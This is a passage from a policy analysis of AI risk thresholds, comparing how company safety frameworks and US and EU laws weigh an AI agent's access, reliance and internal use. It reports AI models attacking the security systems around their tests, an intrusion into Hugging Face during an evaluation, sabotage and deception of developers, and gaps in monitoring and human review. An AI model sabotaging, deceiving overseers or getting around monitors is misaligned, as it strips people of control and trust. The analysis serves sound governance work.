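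OpenAI's cyber thresholds also describe the work of an outside attacker. A model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is rated Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal.

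How well a target is hardened matters mostly to someone who has to break in. OpenAI never meant these thresholds to prevent losses as small as the one at PocketOS. But an agent that already had the credentials for a power grid's control system could do damage on the scale they are meant to prevent, even if its hacking ability was far below the High threshold.

Ranking models by ability can also produce a different order from ranking them by behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. It also describes tests in which models faced very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model, attempted this in 56% of tests with its production safeguards off, while Astra never did. The tests were artificial, so they don't establish which model is safer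 to use, but anyone choosing a model for a sensitive position would want to know both its capability rating and how it behaved in such tests.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold has much the same form. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, a model reached the cyber level if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1, the current one, still puts cyber under misuse, along with weapons and harmful manipulation. Its main addition is an earlier warning. According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, "tracked" capability levels now require a proportionate assessment before a model reaches a critical level. This gives the company more time to prepare, but the tracked levels still measure capability.

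### A threshold that depends on reliance and access

The clearest exception is another row in Anthropic's table, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have "moderate capacity" for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge. Together, these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

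The threshold can therefore cover sabotage that doesn't look catastrophic. An agent that made a failed safety test look like a pass would do no immediate damage, but it would create danger later if the company released a model it should have held back.

A system can also meet the threshold without being inclined towards sabotage. Anthropic asks what the system could do if something directed it towards sabotage, "either deliberately or inadvertently". It considers evidence about the system's inclinations later, as part of the argument that the risk is acceptable.

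Anthropic doesn't define "usage" in its heading "Capability or usage threshold", but this row shows why the word is needed. Suppose a developer uses a model to summarise documents, then gives the same model write access to its training code, and after a few months the staff stop reading most of its changes. The model has learned nothing new, but it may have crossed the threshold. The developer could bring it back below the threshold by withdrawing the access, but this wouldn't work for a threshold based on knowledge of how to make a weapon.

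"Usage" hardly describes the other rows. The two weapons thresholds depend only on what a model can do. The fourth row, on automated research, has one test for what models can do and another for how fast AI is progressing. That pace depends partly on how much a company uses its models.

Anthropic expects the misalignment threshold to apply first inside major AI companies. Systems there may be able to influence how their successors are trained and deployed, and to alter the evidence people use to judge those successors' safety. The threshold may later apply in governments and other high-stakes settings. In its August risk report, Anthropic likewise judged that customers' use of its models was less likely to cause catastrophic harm than its own use.

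This wording answers the objection that a position-based threshold would cover almost every agent with administrator rights. It would not cover the fictional dental software agent, because nothing that agent could reach would make a global catastrophe more likely. The clinics would need some other rule to protect them. The wording might cover an agent with far fewer rights that grades safety tests at an AI developer.

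#### What Anthropic asks for in return

If a system crosses the threshold, Anthropic promises that its published risk reports will describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also recommends that any developer whose system crosses the threshold make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out this kind of sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee it.

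While the risk is merely plausible, a developer can make a simple argument that relies heavily on what the model can't do. Later it will probably need some combination of restricted access and code review, monitoring, tests of the model's ability to sabotage, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive people. Position therefore matters in two ways, because access helps trigger the requirement and restricting access is one way to meet it.

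Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. That is a sensible assumption about tampering with a model's training, since staff who discovered it could retrain the model, but it is less reliable outside AI companies. The defence manufacturer described earlier noticed at once that its software was gone, but its administrator had taken the only backups. If the threshold does spread to governments, assessors should consider irreversible damage even when it would be noticed immediately.

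A year earlier, Anthropic based the requirement for this kind of argument on a model's research skill. Under its previous policy, a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research needed a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. It was becoming hard to show that models such as Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of that threshold, so Anthropic (2026) promised sabotage reports for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they reached it.

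The newer trigger matches the actual danger more closely, because a model doesn't have to be a good researcher to damage research. But it is no easier to measure. The policy doesn't specify how many changes must go unread before a model is "highly relied on", which assets are "sensitive" or how much subterfuge is "moderate", so two careful assessors could disagree about the same agent.

The row on automated research shows that Anthropic can be more exact. One of its tests is whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In the policy's example, if a normal year's progress equals a ninefold increase in effective computing power, doubling the speed means an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year. Even this test requires a judgement about whether AI caused the change, and Anthropic has revised it twice since February. Reliance and access might be easier to count, since a company can check its own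 permissions and review records.

### What changed in version 3

Anthropic's policy was firmer in its first version. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't commit the company to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own.

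Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast development moves, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company still promises to delay in some circumstances. For example, if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes its lead is significant.

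The argument about competitors is stronger for some thresholds than for others. If a rival releases a model that helps people make weapons, Anthropic's restraint may achieve little. But sabotage by Anthropic's own agents takes place on Anthropic's systems, and the company can restrict those agents' access whatever its rivals do. Doing so would slow its research, so competition still matters, but it doesn't make the restriction useless.

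Because the commitment is weaker, crossing the position-based threshold doesn't automatically stop any work. Anthropic publishes an explanation of the risk, which outsiders can criticise. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the explanation is good enough and whether work continues.

Outside review is required only when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information a reader would need to judge the conclusions. A model that crossed only the misalignment threshold wouldn't trigger a review by itself, even if the public report was heavily redacted. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can also request a review.

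*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the automated research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about the company and the safety document is about one model. However, the rule on compulsory review refers to models, so it isn't obvious whether the filing triggers it.

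Anthropic has gone further than the rule requires. When METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research, Anthropic gave it a private version and a large amount of other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. A regulator would probably want to make at least that much compulsory.

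Other companies' thresholds are imprecise too. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework combining the best practice from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had quantified the risk they would accept or specified a capability level at which they would pause development.

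These scores predate Anthropic's version 3 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1. The standard is also demanding, because AI developers lack the decades of accident data that industries such as aviation use to calculate risks. But missing numbers cause a particular problem for thresholds based on position. A developer increases an agent's access a little at a time, and without a number, it is unclear which increase crosses the threshold.

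### Internal use at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI uses position mainly to choose safeguards after a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under its framework, a model rated High for cyber ability needs safeguards against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI reasons that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other risk.

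Only the cyber row of the main table has this requirement. A High rating for AI self-improvement means that a model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The table requires only security controls for such a model, even though it would be deeply involved in building its successors, which is the position Anthropic worries about most.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written when the current version came out in April 2025, discusses this problem. It describes the attention to misalignment during internal deployment as a great improvement on the previous version. But it calls the proposed safeguards inadequate and the commitment weak, because the framework doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

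OpenAI partly addresses this in a second table, which lists abilities the company is still researching, including carrying out a long series of actions without human direction. If a model has that ability, OpenAI may require a report on misalignment safeguards for a High rating in any category. But OpenAI calls this only a "potential response", and it has not decided how the ability should affect the rules for internal deployment.

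Under its framework, OpenAI also reassesses a model after any significant change in its deployment conditions. The examples it lists are allowing customers to train the model further, releasing its weights and adding major features. Giving an internal agent access to the training system could reasonably count as well, although OpenAI doesn't list it. Under the framework, OpenAI can also argue that a misaligned model can't do harm because its permissions are restricted.

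The other part makes it harder to justify thresholds for insiders. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it makes possible an outcome that the same kind of actor could not have achieved at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. On the plainest reading, many insider harms fail this test, because a trusted employee could always have deleted the data or altered the test results. They might pass if OpenAI counted AI agents as a new kind of actor, or considered how cheaply a company can run thousands of them.

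#### OpenAI's changes since the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI has moved closer to a position-based approach since its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. The company said it would revise its framework to better reflect the environments in which models operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that a rewrite was in progress.

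Before the intrusion, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced training runs. It considered these the riskiest because they could combine a capable model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. But the monitoring didn't cover every run that used tools, and the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it monitors all use that involves tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

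OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour may be soon enough to stop a long intrusion like the ones on AISI's test network, but it would have been too late to stop a nine-second deletion. For Astra in public use, OpenAI also has classifiers that can automatically stop suspected unauthorised actions, and stopping a fast, permanent action requires this kind of safeguard.

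OpenAI had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. When Astra was rated Critical, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back other work for longer, and described the new safeguards in public announcements. On 1 September, it judged these safeguards sufficient for release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it, and said that a framework to codify this was still in progress.

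By November, OpenAI was explaining its safeguards by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* has separate parts on containing models during research, on testing and monitoring them in internal deployment, and on protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. This structure is more useful to an assessor than a single list for each capability, because the same model moves through all three positions. But it leaves the original gap if a model has to be good at hacking before its position matters.

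#### Google DeepMind and the treatment of insiders

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a separate threshold for misalignment. A model met it if it could understand its deployment setting and get around basic oversight well enough that the company couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. These criteria are mostly abilities, which resemble Anthropic's "subterfuge", and they didn't include how much access the model had.

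*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* combines misalignment with machine learning research in one category. This suggests that the company, like Anthropic, now thinks misalignment could become dangerous mainly in models that help build other models. The combined category would be less suitable for a misaligned agent in a hospital or a ministry, since such an agent may do no AI research.

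The companies also differ on human insiders. Google DeepMind's new version raises its security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insider threats and well-resourced non-state attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic instead excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard for its chemical and biological safeguards. It explained that its weapons scenario involves many people using an unguarded model, so the few employees who might be able to steal one hardly affect the risk.

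That explanation fits the weapons threshold but not the more advanced one for automated research. For the research threshold, Anthropic recommends that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The restrictions would cover everyone up to the chief executive and would have to account for internal tools with fewer limits than public products. The company also plans to search its development logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, explicitly including AI systems.

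### What the laws require

GovAI notes that regulation in California, New York and the EU builds on company frameworks. Like the frameworks, these laws rely on capability thresholds that developers write for themselves, but most add provisions on internal use.

#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains their capability thresholds and how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

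Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default schedule is every three months, but a developer can propose another reasonable one. Internal use alone is therefore enough to create a duty, whatever the model's level of ability.

The law lets the developer decide what the assessment covers. A developer could describe a model's skills in a summary without listing the systems the model can reach or giving the share of its changes that people review. The public can't request the summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records rules. The developer must also publish a separate report about each new model, but only when it makes the model available to others, so a model that never leaves the company may never have one.

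One of the law's definitions is better suited to insiders. A "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This counts even if it causes no damage outside the developer. Developers normally have 15 days to report such an incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, unless that use was reasonably necessary to develop or evaluate models. That exception could have excluded much of the work that AI developers give their agents. New York has since agreed to amendments that bring the law much closer to California's, though its 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents is shorter.

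Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar and takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits of large developers. An auditor inside the company could see things that no published framework reveals, such as a forgotten access key. But an audit that only checks whether a developer has followed its own framework will cover access only if the framework does.

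All three laws regulate the companies that build the largest models. They place no duties on the customer, who decides what an agent can reach at PocketOS or in a hospital.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, release and use. One way to comply is to follow the code of practice described earlier. Companies that follow it have to define measurable levels of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, and may also use its tendencies, estimates of the risk and other suitable measures. A company could therefore include access or reliance, but it doesn't have to.

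The code includes position in the risk assessment by listing tools and human oversight among its risk sources. Companies that sign it must also tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This disclosure nearly covers the position in Anthropic's misalignment threshold, but it only requires companies to describe these uses, not limit them.

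The Act is less clear on whether it covers a model that a company never releases. It exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. According to its introductory text, the duties on model providers also shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

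A developer might argue that an agent writing the company's training code is doing research and falls under these exemptions. A regulator could reply that the code is essential to the product the company sells, or that the agent runs on a model already on the market. Both arguments are plausible. Whether the exemptions apply is least clear for a powerful model that a company has decided is too dangerous to release, which is also when outsiders have most reason to want an assessment.

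Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026) examines how American and European rules treat AI systems used inside the companies that develop them. It identifies three gaps. Unclear scope can let internal systems escape the rules altogether. Assessments at a single point in time miss changes in systems that companies update continually. Regulators also know far less than developers about what happens inside the companies.

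The second gap is the most important for thresholds based on position. A company may train a new model every few months, but it can change an agent's permissions in minutes, so an assessment could become wrong within days without any change to the model. California's quarterly summaries help a little with this and the third gap, but they depend on what the developer chooses to assess.

Another part of the AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk because of its intended use, regardless of its general ability, which is almost the opposite of a capability threshold. One such use is as a safety component in road traffic management or the supply of water, gas or electricity. Both the company that built the system and the organisation using it have duties. The European Commission proposed delaying these rules in November 2025, but they show that a law can regulate position directly, at least when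 someone declares the intended use in advance. It would be harder to apply them to an ordinary coding agent that happens to find a key to the water system.

The table shows what triggers each requirement and whether a model's position changes it.

| Text | What triggers the requirement | Do access, reliance or internal use change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4, chemical and biological weapons | Help to a novice or a well-resourced team | No |
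| Anthropic 3.4, misaligned systems | Heavy reliance, extensive access and moderate ability together | Yes, all three |
| Anthropic 3.4, automated research | Ability to replace researchers, or much faster AI progress | Partly; it adds protection against insiders |
| OpenAI version 2, High cyber ability | Ability to automate attacks or the exploitation of flaws | Yes, but only after the model reaches High |
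| OpenAI version 2, High self-improvement | Help equal to a good mid-career engineer | No; only security controls are listed |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks | Not the threshold; its security standard now covers insider threats |
| California SB 53 | The developer's revenue and the model's training computation | Internal use does; access and reliance have no separate rule |
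| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Broadly as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | No separate access test; independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | A highly capable model on the EU market | Partly; tools and oversight count as risk sources, but purely internal use may be exempt |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's intended use | Yes, use decides whether the rules apply |

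## Setting the threshold and deciding when to review it

Someone who has to write a threshold can't simply copy one of these texts, because most of them either ignore position or leave its terms vague. There are four main ways to take position into account:

- one capability threshold for all uses, set low enough for the most exposed position
- a separate capability threshold for each position
- a usage threshold, which applies once a system gets a certain kind of access
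- a cap on access, which stays in place until someone shows that wider access would be safe

In this section, serious harm means loss to one organisation, except in the part on keeping models internal, where it means a catastrophe.

### One model in three positions

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model has a 60% chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the organisation will tolerate at most a 10% chance of serious harm per attempt. An attack from outside takes five stages. An agent with a limited internal account needs only two, gaining greater rights and doing the damage. An agent with production credentials needs only to do the damage.

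| Position | Stages left | Chance of serious harm per attempt | Within the 10% tolerance? | Success per stage at which the chance reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 5 | 0.6⁵, about 8% | Yes | 63% |
| Limited internal account | 2 | 0.6², or 36% | No | 32% |
| Production credentials | 1 | 60% | No | 10% |

If the company withdraws the production credentials but leaves the limited account, the chance falls from 60% to 36%, still more than three times the tolerance. It drops to 8% only if the company withdraws the account too. The model itself doesn't change, so a test of its abilities would give the same score in all three cases.

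An agent with no access can't do much work, so the company may prefer to add a check rather than remove access. If the agent has production credentials, a reviewer who approves at most one in six harmful actions would reduce the chance of harm to 10% or less. The professional testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of dangerous commands, which would leave the chance at about 52%. The automated classifier in the same study missed 11%, which would reduce the chance to under 7%, though it might miss subtler commands more often.

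The model passes only narrowly in the outside position. If its success per stage rose from 60% to 65%, the outsider's chance would be nearly 12%. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often apply capability thresholds without a safety margin. The EU code calls for one, to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. With a margin of five percentage points, this model would fail in the outside position.

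The calculation assumes that the stages are independent. A tolerance per attempt keeps the total risk low only if something limits the number of attempts. Ten independent attempts from outside would have about a 55% chance of at least one success.

#### A separate calculation for accidents

An assessor can learn almost nothing about accidents from an agent's success at attack stages. Suppose an agent makes one destructive error per 10,000 sessions and runs 5,000 sessions a month. Its chance of making at least one such error in a month is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. The company should expect about six such errors a year.

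To get the monthly chance of a destructive error down to 10%, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 47,000 sessions. Proving that from its own record would take roughly 142,000 sessions without a destructive error, which is more than two years of work at this pace. It's quicker to limit the damage an error can do. If separate backups and delayed deletion made nine in ten of these errors recoverable, the monthly chance of a lasting loss would fall to about 5% with no change in the agent's error rate.

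### What speaks for each of the four rules

| Rule | Cost to harmless uses | What someone must check | If access grows unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all uses | High | The model's ability | The rule still covers the system |
| Separate thresholds by position | Low | Ability, and the position of every deployment | The system stays in the wrong class |
| Usage threshold | Low | Access and reliance, whenever they change | Nobody applies the rule |
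| Cap on access | Medium, because some useful work has to wait | Whether technical limits enforce the cap | Unlikely if the limits work; likely if the cap is only a written policy |

A single threshold is the simplest rule. In the example it would have to be 10% success per stage, so the company would treat the model as dangerous even on a public website with no tools. This rule is expensive and doesn't show which deployments need attention. Its great advantage is that it works even if nobody knows what an agent can reach. The fictional dental software company mistakenly thought its agent had a limited position, and only a single threshold would have covered that agent despite the mistake. A developer that publishes a model's weights also has good reason to assume the most exposed position, because it can't control where people will use the model.

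Separate thresholds for each class of deployment fit the risk much better. In the example, they would be 63%, 32% and 10%. But someone has to sort every deployment into a class and measure the model well enough to use the thresholds, and few companies that only use AI agents could measure it that well.

A usage threshold needs less measurement than a capability threshold. Anthropic's rule for misaligned systems is partly a usage threshold, since heavy reliance and extensive access help trigger it. A company could set a blunter rule, such as requiring a second reviewer for any agent that can delete both a live system and its backups, whatever model it uses. Anyone with the access record can check whether an agent has that access. But the rule depends on people noticing the change that should trigger it.

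Under a cap, the agent starts with little access, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to expand that access rather than on whoever wants to restrict it. The cap also limits useful work, so staff will press for exceptions. An agent's good record with narrow access is weak evidence for granting it more.

For a company that uses agents built by others, the cap on access seems the best place to start, because the company controls its agents' permissions but probably can't measure the model's capability well. A developer also needs a capability threshold, because a model can cause some harms, such as by helping someone make a weapon, without access to anyone's systems.

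### Proposals that tie access to capability

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) rates each system twice, for what it can do (C1 to C5) and for how much autonomy the company allows it (A1 to A5). The capability rating sets the highest autonomy level a system can have. Reviewers then check whether the risk is acceptable at a given level and, if it isn't, move the system to a lower one. If even A1 is too risky, the project needs a redesign.

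The company has deployed two systems one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and carry out whole repairs by itself (C4), but a bad repair can corrupt other data, so a person supervises the system and approves consequential actions (A3). The other answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells. It could act under supervision (C3), but it only gives advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well.

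Zheng and colleagues also rate the combined system, which matters because the data system's agents reach only C3 on their own. The company can raise or lower a system's autonomy without testing its capability again, so restricting a system takes little work. However, Zheng and colleagues describe how the company assigned the levels and don't measure whether incidents became rarer.

The scheme still needs a record of the access itself, because autonomy and permission can vary independently, which is why *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets them separately. An agent might have permission to take part in a payment but need a person to confirm it first.

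*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses "access" in another sense, to mean who may use a model, and proposes three tiers. Models for learning would have limited abilities, and anyone could use them anonymously. Models for research and development would require more identification and monitoring as their abilities increased. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems. Every use would be logged, and organisations could lose their access.

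Toh and Jain assign a tier using capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field of use, and a combined measure of purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest tier on any of the four decides:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_safety)

Two equally capable systems can therefore end up in different tiers. A research model with a moderate capability score moves towards the top tier if it works for long periods with authority to act outside its own environment. A system may also be placed one tier higher, which in effect caps its access, until its developer has shown that the safeguards work.

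Taking the maximum is cautious and easy to explain, because a good score on one measure can't offset a bad score on another. But the top tier controls who uses the model without limiting the credentials they give an agent. Its expected users include defence, finance and critical infrastructure organisations, which may well give agents the most dangerous credentials. The proposal also focuses on users downstream of the developer, so it does little about a developer's own agents. Toh and Jain would have independent bodies assign the tiers. They accept that the scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands and that some developers would publish powerful models regardless.

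Some proposals let an agent's permissions change with its record. *ARC* (2026), a framework for robots and other autonomous systems, requires more supervised hours and lower rates of human intervention before a system moves up a level. A low intervention rate is good evidence only if the supervisors are paying attention, and people who approve 97% of an agent's requests may not be paying attention. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would let an agent keep its access only while it meets set measures of trust, and would limit it to particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database. Withdrawing access after an agent deletes data doesn't restore the data, so the narrow permissions probably do more good than the trust measures.

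*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has a useful default: it labels any agent that nobody has assessed "unprofiled". The organisation must then have the agent assessed, suspend its work or formally accept a high risk. A vendor's own certificate is not sufficient. This default treats not knowing where an agent stands as a problem, whereas most of the thresholds described earlier would not flag it.

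### Checks before trust and during it

Employers have long matched their checks on people to the access those people will have. Martin and Mercer (2025) apply this to AI in *I'm Sorry Dave*, which expands on their RUSI commentary. They divide personnel security into measures taken before trusting someone, measures taken afterwards, and foundations such as governance and workplace culture.

| Stage | For a person | Possible equivalent for an AI system |
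|---|---|---|
| Before trust | Identity, work history and criminal record | Origin and training data, test results, and a record of past wrongdoing kept by a body such as AISI |
| During trust | Monitoring and confidential reporting by colleagues | Monitoring for unusual actions, and review by models from other vendors |
| Foundations | Governance and culture | A named owner for each agent, and authority to stop it |

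The last entry in the table is an illustration, because Martin and Mercer don't spell out what the foundations would be for AI. They point out that most known human insiders turned to harm after joining, so checks at the start are not enough. An AI system can also change, because its developer may update it, staff may gradually alter its instructions, or an attacker may plant text that it reads. An upgrade can change a model's behaviour, but the upgraded model may get far less scrutiny than the original.

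They also describe privilege creep, in which employees accumulate access over the years because nobody cancels their old rights when they change jobs. An AI system could gain access in the same way, or by persuading a manager that it needs more to do its work. Such a request may be honest, so someone other than the person waiting for the work should decide whether to grant it.

The comparison has limits. Martin and Mercer call the evidence on both human and AI insiders flimsy, and say that much of personnel security rests on custom. Good intentions, which employers look for, are hard to define for a model. But an organisation can run thousands of tests on a model, far more than a job applicant would accept. The result applies to every copy, so one mistaken judgement could be equivalent to hiring a thousand bad employees.

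An organisation also shouldn't rely on vetting alone. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which covers the people inside AI companies, acknowledges that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate insider risk. It proposes that developers report breaches of security rules whether or not anyone meant harm. The same practice would suit agents, since investigators often can't tell malice from a mistake.

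### The debate over keeping the strongest models internal

In November 2026, the position of the strongest models became a subject of public argument. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. More than two dozen people described the internal debates. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. One option is to keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps while selling products built on them for business, science and mathematics.

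Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic's point follows from the earlier example. Withholding a model from the public and giving it to engineers with production credentials raises the chance of harm per attempt from about 8% to 60%, but it should also reduce the number of attempts. If attempts fell from 1,000 to 100, expected successes would fall from 78 to 60, but if attempts fell only to 200, expected successes would rise to 120. Attempts with production access also have different targets, and tampering with a model's training could do far more damage than an attack on an ordinary company.

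Internal safeguards may also be weaker. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Ziosi and colleagues found that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on release.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require 90 days of public use before a company could use a model to develop a better one. He argues that if a company's monitoring is too weak for public use, it is far too weak for a model that helps build its successor, because that model could corrupt the training data or leave gaps in the successor's containment. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, similarly proposes that companies use only publicly released models for internal research.

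There is also a good case for restricting release. Determined strangers can try to get around a public model's safeguards as often as they like, and a company can watch its own staff much more closely than millions of users. Rivals could also use a released model to speed up their own AI research. If the release includes the weights, the company can't monitor, correct or withdraw the copies. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under $200.

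Patel accepts some of this. He would give companies time to build safeguards first, and would let public versions refuse to do advanced AI research. But he also argues that the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before trusting a model to build its successor. I don't think this fully holds for misuse. A model that might help a stranger make a weapon could be reasonably safe with a small vetted team, and a filter for biology questions detects different things from a monitor for tampered code. His argument is much stronger when the company is withholding a model because it can't control it, since keeping the model internal leaves the main danger in place and may put the model where it can do the most damage. His rule could also give a company a reason to release a model too early, because the 90 days wouldn't start until release.

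#### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a cap on access that ends on a set date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes one as part of possible legislation. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future models' abilities. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they began using a new frontier model internally, and the government could block that use.

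*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will itself try a 14-day wait, which applies to research that makes future models more capable. As described, the wait wouldn't prevent a new model from holding production credentials elsewhere in the company. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work.

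*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that would close that gap. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. Until a set number of days after that filing, the developer could use the model internally only for safety testing. The wait would initially be 10 days and might grow to 90, because some problems appear only over long tasks or when many agents work together. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of one named version. The hash makes the rule easy to check because the auditor can tell when the wait began and which version it covers.

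Based on his modelling, Lifland estimates, with high uncertainty, that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. He supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would prefer to pause AI research while seeking an international deal. In setting a threshold, what the company learns during the wait matters more than the delay. A model that fails its tests does not become safer when the wait ends, so a waiting period should be a minimum, and wider access should depend on the results.

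### Events that should reopen a decision

A threshold decision applies to one model in one position, and either can change after the decision is made. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that AI companies repeat background checks on staff periodically, or when an employee's access to sensitive information changes significantly. The same two triggers would work for agents, with a few more added. The figures below continue the invented example.

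| Event | What changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A new credential | The agent has fewer stages to complete | From 36% to 60% per attempt |
| Removal of an approval step | Harmful actions take effect unchecked | From 6% to 60%, if the reviewer had missed one in ten |
| Wider reliance | More sessions, and often less checking of each | At 20,000 sessions a month, the monthly chance of an accident rises from 39% to 86% |
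| A stronger model | Every stage becomes easier | At 70% per stage, the outsider's chance rises from 8% to 17% |
| An incident or near miss | The assumed rates may be wrong | Three destructive errors in a month would have only about a 1.4% chance if the assumed rate were right |

"A stronger model" should include the same model with extra training or better software around it. A company should also reassess after adding a safeguard, because the safeguard may justify wider access or may not work.

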